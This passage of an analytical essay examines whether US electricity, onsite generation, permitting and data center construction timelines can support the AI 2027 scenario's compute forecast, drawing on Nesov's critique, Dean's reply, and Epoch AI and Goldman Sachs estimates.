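Onsite generation avoids the wait for a grid connection and is already standard practice for the largest AI companies. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can produce over 2.1 GW. The computing equipment needs 1.4 GW, which leaves a margin for cooling and engine breakdowns.

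Companies used to want far more backup than that. Data centers traditionally aimed for 99.999 percent uptime, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Meeting that target is very expensive for an isolated power plant, which can't draw power from the grid when a machine fails. AI companies now accept more downtime. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for just 99 percent uptime and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. At 99 percent, a site can be down for more than three and a half days a year, so it needs much less spare equipment.

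Despite the orders, Holbrook and colleagues expect onsite plants to supply only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026. They predict this capacity will at least double every year for several years. Doubling in 2027 would add 3 GW and tripling would add 6 GW. Closing an 11 GW gap would require capacity to grow four- or fivefold.

Equipment is one reason off-grid power can't grow that fast. The main turbine makers are sold out until after 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. Data center companies have turned to piston engines, which utilities buy less often, and to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. An off-grid plant also has to handle sudden swings in demand, because the AI chips' power use rises and falls together. At xAI's first Colossus site, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings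 wear out turbines, and the company installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth them.

Air permits can also add years, because a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year generally needs a full federal-style review. With good pollution controls, a plant running all year reaches that limit at roughly 260 MW, about a quarter of what a gigawatt campus needs. The limit is much lower in areas with dirty air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

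xAI got around some of this by building its second Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi allowed "temporary" turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit, which opponents are challenging in federal court, and in March 2026 approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW. People living nearby have reason to object. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near the first Colossus after xAI installed turbines there.

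Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, one of the two OpenAI sites in the $150 billion of contracts, ran into nearly all of these problems. The developer split its turbines into two plants and asked for a limit of just under 250 tons on each. State officials considered limits that close to 250 tons unenforceable, so the developer lowered both to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments and the prospect of a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92 percent. But in August the state supreme court halted the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline is also late. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027, but not enough for the full 2.45 GW plant until mid-2028.

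The time it takes to get an air permit depends heavily on location. In Texas, one developer paid $900 for a standard permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant and got it in under four weeks. This shows that air permits don't always take several years, though it doesn't prove that the project has customers, money or gas.

### Solar, batteries and flexible demand

Off-grid solar needs neither gas nor an air permit for burning it, but 11 GW of steady power requires 55 GW of panels if they average a fifth of their rated output, plus batteries for the night. That is more than twice the solar that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect for the whole country in a typical year. Solar panels and batteries also deliver too little extra current during a short circuit for ordinary breakers to detect the fault reliably, so a site without engines or turbines needs different protection.

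Connecting solar to the grid avoids that difficulty, but the discount on firm capacity then applies. Texas's record solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress, a magazine about technology and growth. Over roughly the same period, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93 percent to 39 percent of its value in the most expensive hour. Texas has plenty of power at midday, but a data center also needs it in the evening.

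Flexible demand could free up much more. Most power plants that serve the yearly peak have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centers powered down during peaks enough to cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, the grid could support another 76 GW, according to Ostrovsky, nearly three times the 26 GW in the example. That cut is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, and a site designed for 99 percent uptime already allows for about 88 hours of downtime.

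Ostrovsky also points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A utility has to know that the customer will cut back, and someone has to write the rules. PJM wanted to be able to curtail large users that hadn't brought matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. Texas has made more progress. Under rules that took effect in July, a large user there can connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce its power use in real time.

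Flexibility can make up for a shortage of generation at sites that already have their equipment, but it can't replace a missing transformer. If new onsite plants add 3 to 6 GW in 2027, flexible users would have to cover the other 5 to 8 GW of the 11 GW gap. The gap would be larger than 11 GW unless AI got all the firm capacity that the country adds.

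## The objection that data centers are finished too late

A company with a power contract still has to finish the building and fill it with chips. In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies add this capacity in large steps, unlike the smooth curve in the compute forecast. His example was a data center in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI. It would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026 and draw about 1 GW. Nvidia planned to release its Rubin chips one and a half to two years after Blackwell, with about twice the performance per rack. A company that had just finished a 1 GW Blackwell data center would probably wait for Rubin before building anything bigger.

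Nesov expected training on Rubin to start in 2027, possibly only in the second half. By then there would be another reason to wait, because Nvidia planned to follow Rubin about a year later with Rubin Ultra, which has twice as much processor silicon per chip and twice as many chips per rack. Nesov thought one company might have between 1 and 4 GW of Rubin by early 2027, but called 4 GW "a bit sudden". In another discussion of the scenario, Nesov gave 0.5 to 2 GW as more likely. Five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion, and suppliers would have to add factories in 2025 and 2026 for orders they had little reason to expect. (The argument leaves out Google, which trains on its own chips.)

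The training runs in the compute forecast need less than 4 GW at any one time. Multiplying the world's stock by OpenBrain's share, and then by the fraction it uses for training, gives the number of chips in each run:

| OpenBrain's model | Training period | Operations | H100e in use | Power at Dean's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.6M | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9M | 1.3 GW |
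| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 1 × 10²⁸ more | 2.3M | 1.4 GW |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 1 × 10²⁸ more | 2.9M | 1.6 GW |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue Agent-2's training, so the total by December 2027 is 4 × 10²⁸ operations, the top of Nesov's range for late 2027. Doing all of that in one run of a few months would take roughly Nesov's 4 GW, but Dean spreads it over about 20 months. Even at Epoch AI's higher power per chip, Agent-4 would need only about 2 GW. Nesov therefore found the forecast about right at some dates. The disagreement was over the months around the start of 2027, when Nesov expected OpenBrain to have less compute than Dean's chart showed, because the next generation of sites would still be under construction.

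### Dean's reply

Dean agreed with most of this. He also estimated that Rubin would be about twice as efficient as Blackwell after adjusting for chip size, and he expected it to come into use in early 2027. He said he had forecast the jump to 4 GW before he knew about Rubin Ultra. He added that this part of the forecast "starts to be affected somewhat by the intelligence explosion", meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain would urgently need chips for experiments and to run its automated researchers.

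If each month of AI research is suddenly worth far more, it makes more sense to buy Rubin now than to wait a year for better hardware. But a critic who doesn't expect AI to speed up research that much has no reason to accept this, and Nesov's case for waiting still applies. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the scenario's AI progress depends on compute, and its 2027 compute depends partly on that progress.

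Someone who accepts the acceleration might still doubt that it comes early enough. A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs. In the compute forecast, AIs become superhuman coders in the first quarter of 2027, so a site started in response would open in late 2028 at the earliest on that schedule. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could cut construction to as little as one year, but that would still be too late for most of 2027. Companies that urgently needed compute in 2027 could still outbid other customers for chips and finished buildings, or speed up sites already under construction.

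Rejecting the acceleration also helps the forecast in one way. In Dean's forecast, the leading company cuts training from 40 percent of its compute to 20 percent during 2027 because experiments take up so much more. Without automated researchers, the company would have less reason to make that cut. If it kept training at 40 percent, it could do the same training runs with half as many chips in total.

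### What companies have built

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centers from permits, company filings and other records. It counts IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling, so facility power is higher. Abilene had 105 MW of IT power in September 2025, 211 MW from December until at least late March 2026, and 421 MW in May. Epoch AI's timetable had it reaching 843 MW in November. If 843 MW of IT power corresponds to the complete campus's 1.2 GW of facility power, Abilene drew up to about 0.3 GW in early spring and 0.6 GW from May.

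In 2025 Nesov understood that the first 250 MW would be ready by that summer and most of the rest in 2026. That first 250 MW was several months late. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* put Abilene at the top of the state's active data center construction in August 2026. If builders kept to the November date, the site still passed 1 GW in 2026, the year Nesov expected.

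Other companies got close to that size sooner. Since mid-2024, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months:

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
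| February 2027 (expected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (expected) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| May 2028 (expected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

With the same allowance for cooling and losses as at Abilene, 4 GW of facility power is about 2.8 GW of IT power. No site on Epoch AI's list reaches that level by mid-2028, so Nesov was right to doubt 4 GW in one place by early 2027. The expected dates also look a lot like Nesov's steps. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.3 GW in December 2027, but on the expected dates it hardly rises between February 2027 and January 2028, when Dean's forecast adds most of its chips.

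Much larger sites are planned. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a lease for a single campus with as much power as Dean attributes to all of OpenBrain. Nothing on Epoch AI's list suggests that a campus that size could be running by 2027.

### Training across several sites

OpenBrain doesn't need a 4 GW site if it can train one model in several places. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in many small steps. Two sites can each hold a full copy of the model and work through different data. After each step, they exchange and average the changes they calculated, so both start the next step with the same parameters. The sites only have to exchange data once per step, whereas chips inside a site do so constantly.

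Dean expects the largest models of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, one exchange between sites would be 20 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 terabits per second could send in under two seconds. Light takes only about five milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fiber, so distance adds very little. If a step takes half a minute, two seconds is a tolerable delay. The sites could also exchange data less often, although the model might learn less well.

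Much of the work doesn't require all the chips to be in one place. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, benefits most from having them together. In post-training, the model often attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Chips anywhere can generate these attempts, as long as they regularly get an updated copy of the model. Dean expects post-training to take 90 to 95 percent of the leading company's training compute in 2027. By the last quarter, 20 percent of the company's compute would go to training and 5 percent of that to pre-training, so pre-training would use 1 percent of all its chips.

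The forecast has OpenBrain doing more pre-training in 2026, but even then pre-training uses only about 640,000 H100e on average. Nesov put a finished Abilene at 1.25 million H100e, so half of the site would almost be enough. The percentages behind the pre-training figure come from the part of the supplement that Dean labels a best guess, and a company could choose to do much more pre-training. If that guess is even roughly right, the size of the largest site barely limits OpenBrain.

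OpenAI already has several large sites to combine. In mid-2026, Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, had a combined 1.4 GW of IT power, 50% more than the record site. Epoch AI expects them to have 2.2 GW by February 2027, or about 3 GW of facility power if their ratio of facility power to IT power is like Abilene's. Microsoft also uses the Fairwater sites, so OpenAI wouldn't have all of this power. Combining sites is also harder when they have different chips, as Anthropic's sites at New Carlisle and Colossus do.

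Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that both companies were also seeking facilities of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running behind. A gigawatt would require 33 to 50 of these facilities. They could still be useful for running models, which doesn't require one giant cluster.

### How much will open on time

The total capacity that opens matters more for the forecast. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72 percent of American data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters had done so on time. It expects the rate to fall, with about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year opening on time and 50 percent over two years. Shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay. Some projects were also never likely to go ahead, because developers often apply in several regions and build only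 at the best site.

Goldman Sachs' public article describes 13.6 GW of new capacity as scheduled for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, but these figures already allow for delays. According to a summary of Goldman Sachs' full report, *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026), developers have actually scheduled 19 GW for 2026 and 69 GW for 2027. Half of 69 GW is 34.5 GW, close to the published 36.3 GW. The 2026 figures also fit, because the article adds 11.5 GW "even with those conservative adjustments" to the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter, for a total of almost exactly 13.6 GW. Halving the 36.3 GW would therefore count the delays twice. It would leave 18 GW for 2027, well below the 26 GW that Dean's forecast requires in the United States that year.

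Goldman Sachs expects about 36 GW of data centers to open in 2027 after delays, including those that don't run AI. That is more than four times the 8.5 GW that opened in 2025. AI would need 72 percent of the new capacity to reach Dean's 26 GW, which seems possible given how much of the construction is for AI. But with Epoch AI's higher figure for power per chip, Dean's chips would need around 40 GW, more than all the capacity expected to open that year.

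Goldman Sachs' analysts disagree about 2027. The 36 GW figure comes from its commodities team, which also made the 66 GW demand forecast. Its stock analysts, using different data, expect demand to rise only from 39 GW in 2026 to 50 GW in 2027. At the commodities team's 70 percent rate of use, that rise requires about 16 GW of new capacity, which is less than Dean's 26 GW even if every new data center were for AI.

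Warnings that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled spread in the spring. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced them to a Bloomberg article based on data from Sightline Climate, which had found only about 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW expected that year. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, say satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They say most of the supposedly delayed projects had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, they changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that companies rent.

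SemiAnalysis's position is compatible with Goldman Sachs' figure of 50 to 60 percent, because Goldman Sachs starts with a long list of projects and discounts it heavily, while SemiAnalysis leaves out the doubtful ones from the start. However, SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to defend its forecasts, and a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong. Its argument is also mainly about 2026, but 2027 is the year with by far the most to build.

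Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe real delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish 50 MW for the cloud company Nebius in four months, but took 10 or 11. Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, which was to provide part of that, had 67 MW of IT power at the end of 2025 and 262 MW by July 2026.

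If every site were delayed by about half a year, the compute forecast would be much too high. The chips running in December 2027 would be those that Dean expects around the middle of the year. He expects an average of 60 million H100e from March to August, so the world would have roughly 60 percent of the 100 million in use.

Estimates of the delay at Project Jupiter, OpenAI's New Mexico campus, vary widely. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Holbrook and colleagues gave mid-2028 as the date for a full gas supply, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power until 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2028. That is a quarter to a third of the compute that Dean forecasts for OpenBrain at the end of 2027, and it would arrive about a year later.

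Despite such delays, total capacity has grown quickly. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite tracking, that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. That is more than doubling every year, whereas Dean forecasts that total AI power will grow 1.9-fold in 2026. These sites are only part of the total and started from a small base, so they would grow faster than AI capacity as a whole. Still, builders would have to be much later than they have been so far for construction delays alone to make the forecast far too high before 2027.

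### Whether the money lasts

Companies could also run out of money before they run out of power. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, argued that the leading company can't keep raising exponentially larger sums without making a profit. In the scenario, that company has $140 billion of revenue in 2027, while OpenAI's forecast at the time didn't pass $125 billion until 2029. Dean replied that the $140 billion was part of a modal forecast with very fast AI progress, and that he wouldn't defend it as a median for the real world.

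Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that funding might also arrive in steps, because investors would rather see what one expansion earns before deciding whether to pay for the next. As projects get bigger and take longer, each decision comes later. A government could pay for more at once, and Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring compute growth forward by two years.

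OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. If investors do pull back, companies will order fewer chips and need less electricity. Compute could end up far below the forecast without any shortage of power.

### How the authors graded and revised their forecast

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared what had happened in 2025 with the group's own predictions in the scenario. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, though compute growth was mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, and counting all 15 equally raises the average to 75 percent. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it didn't want compute to dominate the result.

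The possible exception was the largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the compute forecast, Agent-1 uses four times as much compute as its predecessor by February 2026. Such a pause would follow from Nesov's argument, since Abilene had only a quarter of its planned power at the time. But companies may have preferred to use their chips for other things. They also publish so little about training that the authors were very unsure whether there had been a pause.

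If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors changed this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. They based the change on the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model they had released in December 2025.

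In its later update, for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, slightly higher than its earlier estimate, after dropping the late-2025 compute predictions from the comparison. At 75 percent, AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers by mid-2027. The group's own forecasts had moved slightly earlier, mainly because they now also used revenue and the speedup that programmers get from AI. The group hadn't updated the model's compute inputs since December, and one author had since come to expect more investment in data centers. In its next scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing to delay it.

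The group has also been working on a new compute forecast, which was still forthcoming when Europe 2031 used it. The old forecast had AI reaching 435 GW worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031, which says it follows the new one, projects about 370 GW by 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. The new forecast doesn't seem to imply much less demand on the American grid, because it puts 87 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States in 2026, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 page.

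Neither the February grading nor the later update gives electricity, grid connections or late construction as a reason for changing the forecast. Europe 2031 attributes the slower growth mainly to a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In 2025, Dean had similarly predicted that limits on wafer production would slow the growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.
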